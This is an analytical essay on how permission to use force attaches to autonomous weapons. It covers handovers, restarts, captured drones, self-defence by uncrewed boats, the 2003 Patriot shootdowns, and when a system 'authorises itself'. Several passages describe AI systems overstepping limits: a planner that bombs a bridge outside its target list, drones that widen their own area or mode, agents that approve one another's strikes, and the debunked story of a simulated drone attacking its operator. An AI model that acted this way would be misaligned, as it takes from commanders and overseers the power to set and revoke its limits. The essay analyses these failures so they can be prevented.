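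Software that survives the loss of its drone has no combatant status to keep, and whether a machine may use force to protect itself is a separate question. The pilot knows that the mission is over, but the software may have no information indicating this, and its mission file may still contain the order to attack the bridge.

### Mission, operator, software or tested system

Suppose a commander permits an operator to send a drone to attack one type of military lorry on a stretch of road until 15:00. The permission might attach to the mission, the operator, the software, or the tested combination of software and drone. The table shows what each view implies if something changes before 15:00.

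| Event | Attached to the mission | Attached to the operator | Attached to the software | Attached to the tested combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator loads the software into a ground robot | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lapses |
| Another unit's identical drone takes over | Survives | Lapses | Survives | Survives |
| The drone restarts without its orders | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
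| The enemy captures the drone and switches it on | Lapses | Lapses | Survives | Survives |

Permission can't belong to the drone or its software, because an enemy who captured the drone would then acquire the permission too. The ground robot counts against the views that permission belongs only to the operator or only to the mission, because nobody has tested whether the software can recognise a lorry from the ground. The most defensible answer is probably that a permission allows this operator to use this tested system, with this software, on this mission, and lapses if any of the four changes in a way the commander did not provide for.

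### Software in a new vehicle

Software trained on pictures of lorries from above may perform badly on a ground robot, whose camera shows them from the side. Even on another drone, a cheaper camera can change what the software matches.

US rules handle such changes through review and testing. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when substantial changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. The list does not include the vehicle. A move from the air to the ground would presumably count as a new environment, but a move to a drone with a poorer camera might not.

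Other duties cover smaller changes. Any change made after a system's initial operational tests needs appropriate testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The armed services must legally review a weapon when they modify it as well as when they acquire it. Senior field commanders must use each system in line with its design, testing and approval, so they cannot make up for missing tests by writing a broader permission. The deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover these other duties.

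The rules work only if someone notices the change. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, not all of them weapons. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

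Software is also likely to move between systems more often. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since September 2026, that makes code reuse the Pentagon's default. The instruction also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. But this approval does not show that the code works safely in every vehicle that might run it.

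In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth forbids the services to repeat some safety reviews. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the ban covers the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* omits "configuration" from its summary, but the word matters because software in a new vehicle is a new configuration. Somebody may still have to decide whether a change is risky before the review that would measure the risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, so a quicker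 review does not give anyone permission to fire.

### A task handed to another drone

If the drones in a swarm are identical, a handover between them need not change the tested combination, but it can still change the target. Suppose drone A is following a lorry chosen by the operator, and a gunner shoots the drone down. Drone B gets the lorry's last known position four seconds later. At 60 km/h the lorry has moved 67 metres, and B may find two lorries in the area. To avoid choosing between them itself, B needs a continuous track of the original lorry, an image good enough to recognise it, or a new decision from the operator.

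B also cannot tell whether A has crashed or has only lost its radio. If both attack, a permission for one strike results in two. One safeguard is to let only one drone hold the permission at a time. A's copy would expire after a set time, and B could not attack until A had handed over the permission or that time had certainly passed.

In a mixed swarm, B may carry a different warhead from A. Blast distance grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive charge, so eight times as much explosive reaches about twice as far and affects about four times the ground area. The commander based the judgement about civilian harm on A's warhead, and it may not hold for B's.

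Some handovers also go from one chain of command to another. CSIS wants US forces to have software that lets an army reconnaissance drone direct a navy loitering munition that is closer to the target. The target and the purpose stay the same, but the army commander may have no authority over the navy's weapons. Someone with that authority must approve the strike, either at the time or in advance, when the two services agree to share weapons.

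### A restart without memory

If a drone loses power for a second, its software may restart without part of its orders, even though the commander has not withdrawn the permission. A soldier who woke after a blast with no memory of the orders would know that something was missing and could ask. Badly written software might treat a missing end time as no time limit, so a permission meant to end at 15:00 would never expire.

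Engineers can store the orders in memory that survives a power cut, but if the operator revokes the permission while the drone is off, the stored copy will still look valid. The drone should therefore start disarmed and stay disarmed until an operator confirms the order.

Such a rule fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets "once activated". If activation is a human act, an automatic restart is not a new activation. The Department of Defense also gives testers a method for describing a system's possible operating states and how it moves between them, called a "state transition matrix". Testers could use it to confirm that the system cannot go from "restarted" to "armed" without an action by the operator.

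### A captured weapon

An enemy who captures the drone gets its software and target profile, but not the permission of the commander who sent it. The captor's commanders may decide to use the drone under their own rules, but they would not have the original test results, and the drone might treat their own lorries as targets. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review the legality of any new weapon they acquire or adopt, which presumably includes a captured weapon that is new to them.

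*Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* covers a similar change of control on land. A force that relies on fences and guards to keep civilians away from its anti-personnel mines must clear them before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over and accept responsibility for the protections and the clearance. If enemy action drives the force out, it is excused from these duties until it regains control. Whoever takes the ground must maintain the protections as far as feasible. The duty to guard the mines therefore follows control of the area, but the force that laid them remains responsible for having used them.

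If the original owners recover the drone at 14:30, the permission should not take effect again for the last half-hour, because the enemy may have altered the software. The US directive requires anti-tamper measures suited to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. One such measure would be to keep the warhead's digital arming key at the control station. A captor could then fly the drone but would find it harder to arm the warhead.

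### When targeting software counts as the weapon

In all these cases the weapon is a vehicle with software inside it. CSIS argues that this view is outdated, because software that directs many drones can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent might be software inside a munition or software that commands munitions.

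The existing US definition of an autonomous weapon system depends on what the system does, not what it is made of. If software at headquarters picks a lorry and a munition only flies to it, a review of the munition will not examine how the software made that choice. The US directive applies only to weapon systems, so a manufacturer might claim that it does not cover the headquarters software.

Under CSIS's definition, permission would probably attach to the software rather than the individual drone, though CSIS does not say where it would lie. The commander would activate the software, and the permission would have to list the munitions the software may command and cap the total number of attacks. Handing a targeted lorry from drone A to drone B would then be a step inside one weapon system, and would need no new permission if both drones were on the list and the commander had allowed for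 such handovers. A software update would need much more attention, because it could change the choice of targets for every munition at once.

Testing would remain a problem. CSIS wants US software to work with any drone that any service buys, and it reports that Ukraine fields around 400 types. Testing each monthly update on 400 types would take 4,800 tests a year. Engineers would presumably test only a sample, and the permission should perhaps then exclude the types they left out.

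CSIS also suggests that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its own definition. A program that ranks targets for an officer, who then approves each strike, may contribute to a death but does not attack anything without further human intervention. The ICRC leaves such decision-support tools out of its paper on autonomous weapons. CSIS's narrower definition is more persuasive, and the existing directive already allows for some weapons spread across a network, since it exempts certain supervised defences from senior review even when the weapon is not at the base it protects.

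The Just Security article also predicts that autonomy will spread across networks of connected platforms, but favors clarifying the current definitions over replacing them. The White House's 90-day deadline for an updated directive passed in early September 2026, apparently without a published replacement.

### When only the situation changes

A permission can also become outdated while the operator, software and vehicle stay the same. For example, the situation could change at 02:10, when the munition is partway through its 02:00 to 02:40 search of Box 4 for enemy radars.

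If a ceasefire begins, the radar is still a military object, but the government has withdrawn the authority to attack it. The munition cannot sense that change, but a commander who knows a ceasefire is close can set an earlier end time or delay the launch. The mine treaties also rely on people, because they require states to deal with their mines after the fighting stops.

If the radar's crew surrenders, the law forbids attacking them. They might announce their surrender by radio or hang a white sheet from the antenna. A munition with only a radar receiver cannot detect the sheet. A camera would help only if engineers had trained the software to recognise surrender. Even then, an enemy could hang sheets on antennas its troops were still using.

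Civilians entering the area do not change the status of the target, but they may make the attack disproportionate. One farmer at the far end of the box may make little difference, while a line of refugees stopping beside the radar may make the expected harm excessive. The munition cannot determine whether the attack is proportionate by counting people.

In an exercise, the permission covers only mock targets. Troops might practise against a van that imitates an enemy radar while a real air-traffic radar with a similar signal operates nearby. The munition's sensors can't detect that the van is part of an exercise, so it can tell the two apart only by other differences that they measure. AI agents have already attacked real computer systems during tests. For weapons, using an inert warhead and setting a boundary that excludes the real radar is safer than relying on the munition to recognise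 the mock target.

A US system may also take part in an exercise before its final senior review, because the Department of Defense's definition of "fielding" excludes testing, exercises and experiments. The directive's rules on testing and careful use still apply. These limits will matter more if US forces follow CSIS's advice to start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

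Under Additional Protocol I, forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC notes that some precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel has no such restriction, so it also applies to the people carrying out the attack. If a bus appears after a crew has released a laser-guided bomb, the crew can sometimes still comply by moving the laser spot to an empty field.

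The words "becomes apparent" create a difficulty because, if nobody watches the munition after launch, a change in Box 4 may never become apparent to anyone who could stop the munition. On a narrow reading, the duty would then never arise, and a force could reduce its obligations by watching less. That would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's other requirements of constant care and all feasible precautions. A commander who gives up the means of noticing a change should therefore have to compensate before launch, perhaps by setting tighter limits on time and area or using another weapon.

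Most current practice avoids the problem because, according to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, though mines are an exception.

Engineers can also make a weapon stop when it detects certain changes, but whether it stops depends on how they write the condition. Suppose a munition with a camera attacks unless it detects people within 50 metres of the target. In thick fog it detects nobody and attacks. If the condition requires a clear view of the surrounding 50 metres with no people in it, fog stops the attack. The second version will waste more munitions, and the camera still cannot detect a family inside a building.

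A suspended attack also needs a rule for when it may resume. If the commander's original instructions say that the munition must hold while a bus is within 50 metres and may continue once the bus has left, then continuing stays within the original permission. If an operator orders the pause, the munition should wait for an operator to lift it, because the order may have had another cause, such as a ceasefire that will still be in force after the bus has gone.

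## May an uncrewed system use force in self-defence?

A commander who permits a search of Box 4 chooses the place, the hours and the type of target beforehand. In self-defence the attacker determines all three, so whoever drafts the rules cannot specify them in advance. Self-defence is therefore the hardest permission to limit, for people as well as machines.

The US standing rules of engagement cover American forces abroad in peace and war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued them in 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy. Under these rules, every unit commander has an "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The commander needs no further order to do so, and may be failing in a duty by holding fire too long.

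The US defines "hostile act" and "hostile intent" broadly. Force used to impede a unit's mission counts as a hostile act, even if the unit itself is not attacked. A threat must be imminent to show hostile intent, but imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level may decide that a threat is imminent. The response may exceed the attack in means and intensity, but must not go beyond what is required. Forces should give a warning if time and circumstances permit, and may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues.

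Most rules of engagement (ROE) contain a clause preserving the right of self-defence, according to Boddens Hosang. Countries differ on how far superiors may limit that right. According to an article from the Royal Australian Navy, a corporal facing an imminent threat to life may shoot regardless of the ROE, but the ROE may cancel or modify a frigate captain's right to defend the ship.

Soldiers rely heavily on these rules. Gaston (2017) writes that most international soldiers who fired their weapons in conflicts like Afghanistan did so after an ambush or bombing, or when a suspected suicide bomber sped towards a checkpoint. Their authority typically came from self-defence or the related rules on hostile acts and intent. Gary Corn, a US Army colonel, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the American rules have blurred the line between self-defence and planned attacks.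 Rules for a machine could do the same. If a drafter allows a drone to attack only one type of radar for 40 minutes, then adds "and may defend itself", the drone has a second permission to use force, with no limit on target or time.

### National, unit and individual self-defence

The US rules distinguish three kinds of self-defence. National self-defence protects the country, its forces and, in certain circumstances, its citizens and their property. Unit self-defence protects a unit and other US forces nearby. Individual self-defence is a right of service members, though their unit commander may limit it.

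Individual self-defence does not fit an uncrewed vehicle. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* traces it to the right to life, and a drone has no life to protect. Its operator may be safe, hundreds of kilometres away. If a robot shoots to protect a soldier beside it, the legal basis is the defence of the soldier.

Unit self-defence applies readily when the vehicle is working alongside people. A destroyer's captain could fire an uncrewed escort boat's gun to stop a missile, just as the captain could fire the ship's own gun. An uncrewed boat patrolling alone is harder to classify. US doctrine has described unit self-defence as the defence of a "force element", which could include such a boat, but someone ashore would have to be the unit commander.

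National self-defence covers US forces and some property, so it may be the best fit for the lone boat. The department has redacted the part of the rules that details when a unit commander may use it.

The boat's legal status is also unsettled. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be "manned by a crew". The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* says the spread of vessels without crews has arguably made some of the old criteria outdated. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that a craft's legal treatment may depend on whether it counts as a ship or vessel. The US Navy nevertheless claims sovereign immunity for its uncrewed craft. Such immunity bars other states from seizing or searching them, but it does not determine how much force the navy may use to stop a seizure.

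### Does it matter that nobody is aboard?

One view is that a state may defend an uncrewed military craft much as it defends a crewed one. The craft belongs to the state and helps protect it, and a government that never responds to the loss of drones may encourage rivals to destroy more of them. The US standing rules already allow force to protect some property. For example, they treat it as a hostile act if foreign forces use force to disrupt the recovery at sea of American assets vital to national security, such as nuclear weapons. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the International Court of Justice also left open whether the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence.

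The opposing view is that the threshold should be higher when no life is at risk. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* argues that not every unlawful use of force is an "armed attack", the event that triggers a state's right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It cites *Oil Platforms* and the court's earlier *Nicaragua* judgment, which reserved that term for the gravest uses of force. Even if the destruction of a drone qualifies, the response must be necessary and proportionate.

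Part of this disagreement is about what a government may do after losing a drone, which is a different question from what the drone may do while someone is attacking it. Three invented cases involving an uncrewed patrol boat in peacetime show why the second question depends on who would be hurt:

- A missile is approaching the boat. Shooting down the missile harms nobody, so there is little reason to forbid it if the surrounding area is clear.
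- A fishing crew is trying to tow the boat away. Firing on the crew would kill people to save equipment.
- The same crew is towing away a boat whose radar is the only protection a nearby crewed ship has against missiles. Losing the boat could now cost lives.

The higher threshold seems right in the second case. The boat can sound a warning, speed away, erase its data or even sink itself. As Arkin pointed out about robots in general, it does not need to survive. Lethal force is easier to justify in the third case, but only if a missile attack on the ship is imminent. Software on the boat would have trouble telling these two cases apart, because they differ in the danger to another ship.

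In a war, the question matters less, because nobody has to wait for a hostile act before attacking a force already declared hostile.

There is little state practice so far. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Global Hawk surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the aircraft was in international airspace, which Iran disputed. President Trump called off retaliatory strikes, saying he had been told they might kill 150 people and that this would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. But in January 2020, after killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the United States told the UN Security Council that shooting down the drone had been one of a series of armed attacks. A UN special rapporteur called that classification questionable. The United States had therefore claimed that the loss of a drone could trigger the right of self-defence, but it had not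 bombed anyone over that loss alone.

### The defensive exemption in the US directive

The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires. Two of the exemptions cover defensive weapons that can shoot without asking an operator:

| What the weapon defends | Must an operator supervise it? | What it may target | Limited to urgent or mass attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
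| Bases with personnel, and vehicles, ships or aircraft with people aboard | Yes | Equipment only | Yes |
| Deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Yes | Equipment only | No |

The second exemption was new in 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department can now put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle without the special approval that the 2012 text would have required. He notes that the new exemption omits the limit to "time-critical or saturation attacks".

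The exemption for uncrewed boats doesn't require urgency, unlike the one for weapons that defend crewed ships, and this omission is hard to justify. Weapons that defend a crewed ship can fire without approval because a person may be too slow to stop an incoming missile, and the crew may die. An uncrewed boat has no crew to lose, so its owners can more easily accept the risk of waiting for a human decision.

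Both exemptions allow a weapon to select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. A gun that selects individual intruders is therefore not exempt. But an exempt weapon could kill people, because aircraft and vehicles count as equipment and may have people inside. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and ordinary approval.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, a supervised defensive weapon, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. A Patriot battery has launchers, a radar that tracks aircraft and missiles, and a control station where the crew can choose to approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

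The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so would have threatened the battery. The battery's crew sent the coded "friend or foe" challenge and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

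A board of inquiry at the UK Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. It blamed a combination of failures:

- **Settings:** The software used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter, to match the known threat from Iraq.
- **Identification:** The Tornado's transponder was probably not working, most likely because of a power failure. The battery had also not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes.
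- **Communications:** The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit. The crew had to rely on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- **Training:** The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

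The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that Patriot had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's more detailed account (*Army of None*, 2018), the radar showed a false missile track, probably because of interference between radars. The battery was in automatic mode, but its crew had kept the launchers on standby to prevent them from firing. When headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", they fired without an order to shoot, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft.

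If this account is right, the order to ready the launchers acted as permission to fire because of a setting that the person giving it had overlooked. A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, but relied on the same wrong classification as the machine and had little else to check it against.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not the conditions in Iraq. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft.

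### When two defensive systems meet

In both Patriot incidents, only one side was using an automatic weapon. If rival navies both use them, a defensive move by one navy's weapon may trigger the other's. Suppose uncrewed boats A and B meet in international waters. Neither navy wants a fight, but each boat's software treats a close approach and a targeting radar as signs of hostile intent.

1. B approaches to identify A.
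2. A switches on its targeting radar in case B attacks.
3. B detects the radar, turns its bow towards A to present a smaller target, and switches on its own.
4. A's software combines the turn, the radar and the short distance, classifies the threat as imminent, and fires.

Each response makes sense as a precaution, but the boats have no way to tell one another so. The US rule that defensive force may exceed the attack could make such a loop worse. Suppose, very roughly, that each boat answers with 1.2 times the threat it measures. After ten moves, the threat level has grown to

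1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times its starting value. If B instead answers with 0.8 times what it measures, each pair of moves multiplies the level by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the confrontation gradually fades. One cautious side can therefore be enough to prevent escalation, though it also accepts a greater risk if the other boat really is attacking.

At one second per move, the ten moves take ten seconds. If an officer on one side spends a minute on each of that side's five moves, all ten take about five minutes. That is long enough to call the other navy by radio, check whether an exercise is under way or order the boat to turn away. The delay helps only if the officer uses it and has information that the boat lacks. An officer who approves every response after a minute only slows the escalation. A minute may also be too long to wait if the boat faces a real missile.

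### Evidence beyond scenarios

Much of the case for this escalation risk is theoretical. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, hypothesises that uncrewed vessels may contribute to unpredictable escalation in confrontations short of war, partly because the law at sea is unclear, but she does not consider escalation inevitable. The Lieber Institute's *The Influence of Weaponry on the Jus ad Bellum* argues that weapons that are hard to defend against can push both sides to strike first. The argument is about weapons in general, so it supports the worry about autonomous systems only indirectly.

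*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Other researchers have seen language models escalate in simulated crises. Such games can show how escalation might happen, but not how often it would happen between real navies.

One real incident resembles half of the loop. In the same week as the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft and fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, which belonged to an American Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. A defensive sensor had provoked a defensive shot, although a person fired it and both sides were allies.

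In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes as trading programs responded to one another's sales. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped to stop the fall. This supports the idea that a short delay can break a loop of automated reactions. However, no one can impose a pause on two rival navies the way an exchange can halt all its traders at once.

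Confrontations over drones have been less dangerous than the scenarios suggest. Iranian jets fired at a US Predator in 2012 and missed, and China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and returned it after a protest. In June 2019, Iran fired at a US Reaper and missed, shortly before it shot down the Global Hawk. None of these incidents led to an immediate American military strike. In each case people had time to decide what to do, and no one had died, which probably made restraint easier. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if software chose the response within seconds. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of two opposing autonomous weapons firing on each other because each mistook the other's defence for an attack.

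## When does a system authorise itself to use force?

A system authorises itself to use force when it creates, widens or revives a permission without a decision by a person entitled to grant it. An uncrewed boat that fires because its software misreads another boat's turn as hostile intent has not done this. Somebody allowed it to fire on boats that show hostile intent, and it applied that rule badly. Either failure can kill the same people. Better sensors can reduce mistakes like the boat's, but they do not stop a system from changing its own limits.

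### Applying a permission and creating one

One way to tell whether a system has applied a permission or created one is to compare the list of attacks a commander has permitted before the system acts with the list afterwards. A system that picks an attack from the original list is applying a permission. If the list has grown and nobody entitled to extend it has done so, the system has created a permission. A drone that is permitted to attack lorries and mistakes a bus for one makes an attack that was never on the list, but it has not created a permission, because the list is unchanged.

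Suppose a commander permits a drone to attack military lorries on a stretch of road until 15:00, with an operator approving each strike. The table separates five things that people discussing autonomous weapons often confuse.

| What the system does | Example | Applies or creates a permission? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches an object to an approved profile | The drone recognises a lorry of the listed type | Applies | Whether a person must still select each target |
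| Judges that a condition is met | A checkpoint gun classifies a speeding car as hostile | Applies, if people set the test | How vague the test may be |
| Switches to a less supervised mode | The drone stops waiting for the operator's approval | Creates, unless an entitled person approved the switch beforehand | Whether a designer's setting counts as approval |
| Widens its targets, area or time | The drone is still hunting at 15:10 | Creates | Whether the commander's purpose can imply the extension |
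| Starts hostilities | A border robot fires on a neighbour's patrol in peacetime | Creates, unless the government decided beforehand to answer that event with force | Whether a government may delegate that decision |

People who object to machines matching targets are usually objecting to what the commander permitted. They do not claim that the machine exceeded it.

A system that judges hostile intent comes closer to authorising itself, because the term is so vague. If people wrote a checklist of signs and a commander accepted it, the machine is applying their test. But the test may change if the software keeps learning during the mission. Suppose it treats any vehicle that scores 0.9 or more as hostile, and at first 2 vehicles in every 1,000 reach that score. A month later, 15 in every 1,000 do, although the traffic is the same. The threshold is still 0.9, but in practice the system has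 widened its permission to attack by 13 vehicles in every 1,000, and nobody has reviewed the change.

The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning offline, so that people control the data and the changes.

Armed forces also widen permissions, and are often entitled to. The ICRC warns of a recent trend towards looser limits on where forces use autonomous weapons and against what. A commander who enlarges a drone's permitted area may be acting unwisely or even unlawfully, but has made a decision that others can question, and there is no such decision when the drone enlarges the area itself.

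Hostilities can start even if a machine stays within its permission. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) repeats a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet at the border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and fires his rifle by accident, and the Russian robot reacts to the shots. If Russian commanders had allowed the robot to return fire, shooting back would be within its permission, but it might still start a war that no government had chosen. The fault would then lie mainly with whoever permitted a robot to return fire at a tense border without considering accidents.

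### Where France draws the line

The French committee, which advises the armed forces minister, distinguishes weapons that keep to set limits from weapons that can change them. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly on engaging targets, beyond a set framework. The French government has renounced such weapons. The committee would still allow "partially autonomous" weapons. After assessing the situation, a commander could assign one to identify and attack targets within limits of time and space.

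Several of its guidelines protect those limits:

- Only the chain of command may change a mission's targets or cancel the mission.
- In an urgent situation, the chain of command must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new limits.
- One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits without the chain of command's approval.

A committee report from PACE (2023), the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, draws the line much earlier and treats weapons that select and eliminate targets without meaningful human control as already illegal. A drone that hunts lorries by itself within a fixed area could be acceptable to France but unlawful in the committee's view, depending on what counts as meaningful control, even though it has not authorised itself by either standard.

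The French line fits the idea of self-authorisation well, but France gave up little by adopting it, since the French military's definitions describe fully autonomous weapons as systems that "do not yet exist". The committee also concedes that in exceptional cases a commander might accept a system overriding its specifications for an operational advantage. Accepting this in advance would amount to pre-delegation with very vague limits, and accepting it afterwards cannot authorise an attack that has already happened.

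### A drone that changes mode under jamming

One of the four responses to a lost link is for the weapon to start choosing its own targets after jamming. When designers have built this in, it is hard to say whether the weapon has authorised itself, because the software is doing what they intended. But engineers at a drone manufacturer are not entitled to authorise attacks, so the answer depends on what the chain of command knew and approved.

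If a commander with the authority to approve unsupervised attacks knew about the setting and allowed the switch, this is pre-delegation, and the drone is acting on permission given in advance.

If the commander knew about the setting but the ROE reserved such attacks for a higher headquarters, the attack is unauthorised. The commander is at fault for exceeding their authority, and the drone has only followed an invalid order.

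If nobody in the chain of command knew the mode existed, nobody with the authority to approve it made that decision. The drone has widened its own permission, even though the code worked correctly. This is probably the most realistic of the three dangers, because a software update can add a mode without anyone telling the unit that flies the drone.

Jamming would prevent the drone from requesting new limits mid-mission. Under the French guidelines, the commander would therefore have to include the switch in the original limits or do without it.

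### One agent approves another

Suppose drone B finds a lorry 300 metres beyond the end of the permitted road. The drone's software asks the swarm's coordinating agent, A, for approval to strike, and A replies "approved". The log shows a request and an answer, much as it would if an officer had approved the strike.

A can pass on only the authority a person has given it. If a commander allowed A to assign any military lorry in the district as a target, B may attack because A is applying the commander's permission. If A's orders also stop at the end of the road, the attack is unauthorised despite A's approval.

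Adding more agents to a chain of approval does not add authority. If ten agents approve a request in turn, the tenth has no more authority than a person gave the first. If two agents can approve each other's requests, there may be no person at the start of the chain.

A can still check B's decision to fire and veto it. If A replies that the lorry is outside the permitted area, B should hold fire or ask a person.

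Developers of civilian AI agents have had to write rules for a similar situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, including when one Claude agent directs others. The directing agent instructs the others, but it should treat what they send back as information, not orders. Businesses that build products on Claude can give their users permissions, but no more than the businesses have themselves.

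Both rules would suit a swarm. A could treat B's request as information without treating it as an extension of its orders, and A could not grant more authority than it had. However, the rules only describe how Anthropic intends a general-purpose model to behave, and the company acknowledges that its models may not always do so.

### A planner with a broad goal

A commander tells planning software to stop supplies reaching the enemy's northern positions by dawn, and lists military lorries on the coast road as targets. The software calculates that destroying a railway bridge would stop more supplies than destroying every lorry, and sends a drone to bomb the bridge.

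The planner gave itself permission when it treated the commander's goal as approval to attack a bridge that wasn't on the target list. The goal described the result the commander wanted, and the list limited how the planner could achieve it. This is true even if the bridge is a lawful target and the commander would have approved the attack if asked.

If the commander had supplied no list and the ROE had allowed the planner to attack any military objective in the region, the bridge would have fallen within that permission, and the planner would not have authorised itself. Such a broad permission might well breach the duty to take precautions, but the person who issued it would be responsible for that.

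Much of the doubt comes from careless wording. "Targets include military lorries" could be read as permitting an attack on the bridge, which "attack only military lorries" would rule out. An officer who receives the first version may ask what else it includes, but planning software might not request clarification unless engineers have designed it to.

### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

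A widely shared story from 2023 seemed to show a machine pursuing its goal despite a human veto. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, so the drone responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. He said that after further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

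No such test took place. On 2 June 2023, the society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still thought the outcome plausible. Air Force Times' *Air Force officials' musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had been run. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence for the original account.

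The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave, and tests of real AI agents are a better guide. It does illustrate the choice between letting a drone attack unless it receives a refusal and requiring a new approval for each missile site. Destroying the tower helps the imagined drone only under the first rule. Under the second, cutting the link leaves it without permission to attack. Its training would still have to penalise unapproved attacks, because a drone that scores points for every destroyed site would gain by ignoring the missing approval.

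### Why permission has to come from outside

The case against self-authorisation can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Authority to use force must come from someone other than the agent it constrains.
2. That source must be able to refuse the permission, revoke it and answer for it.
3. A permission that a system issues to itself has no outside source, and no one has refused, can revoke or will answer for it.

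It follows that such a permission gives the system no authority to use force.

The first premise follows from the purpose of a limit. If a munition has to stay inside Box 4 but can redraw the box whenever it finds a radar outside, the box does not limit it. But the premise has exceptions for people. A soldier under attack does not need a superior's permission to defend their own life, and governments decide for themselves whether to fight, although constitutions, voters and international law constrain them. Neither exception applies to a drone, which has no life to defend and does not represent a country. The premise is therefore best limited to agents that act on someone else's behalf.

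The two agents in the swarm show why the second premise is needed. A is "someone other than" B, so A's approval could be enough if the first premise stood alone. But A cannot answer for the attack. The French committee holds that nobody can attribute responsibility to a weapon. A person or an institution has to answer for the attack, though which one should do so in law is a separate question.

Requiring that the source of a permission be able to revoke it is too strict. Nobody can recall a Harpy after launch, and a British prime minister killed in a nuclear attack cannot withdraw a letter of last resort. A more accurate requirement is that a person either can revoke the permission or has set its limits in advance, including when it ends. A self-issued permission fails this weaker test too, because the system that issued it could also extend it.

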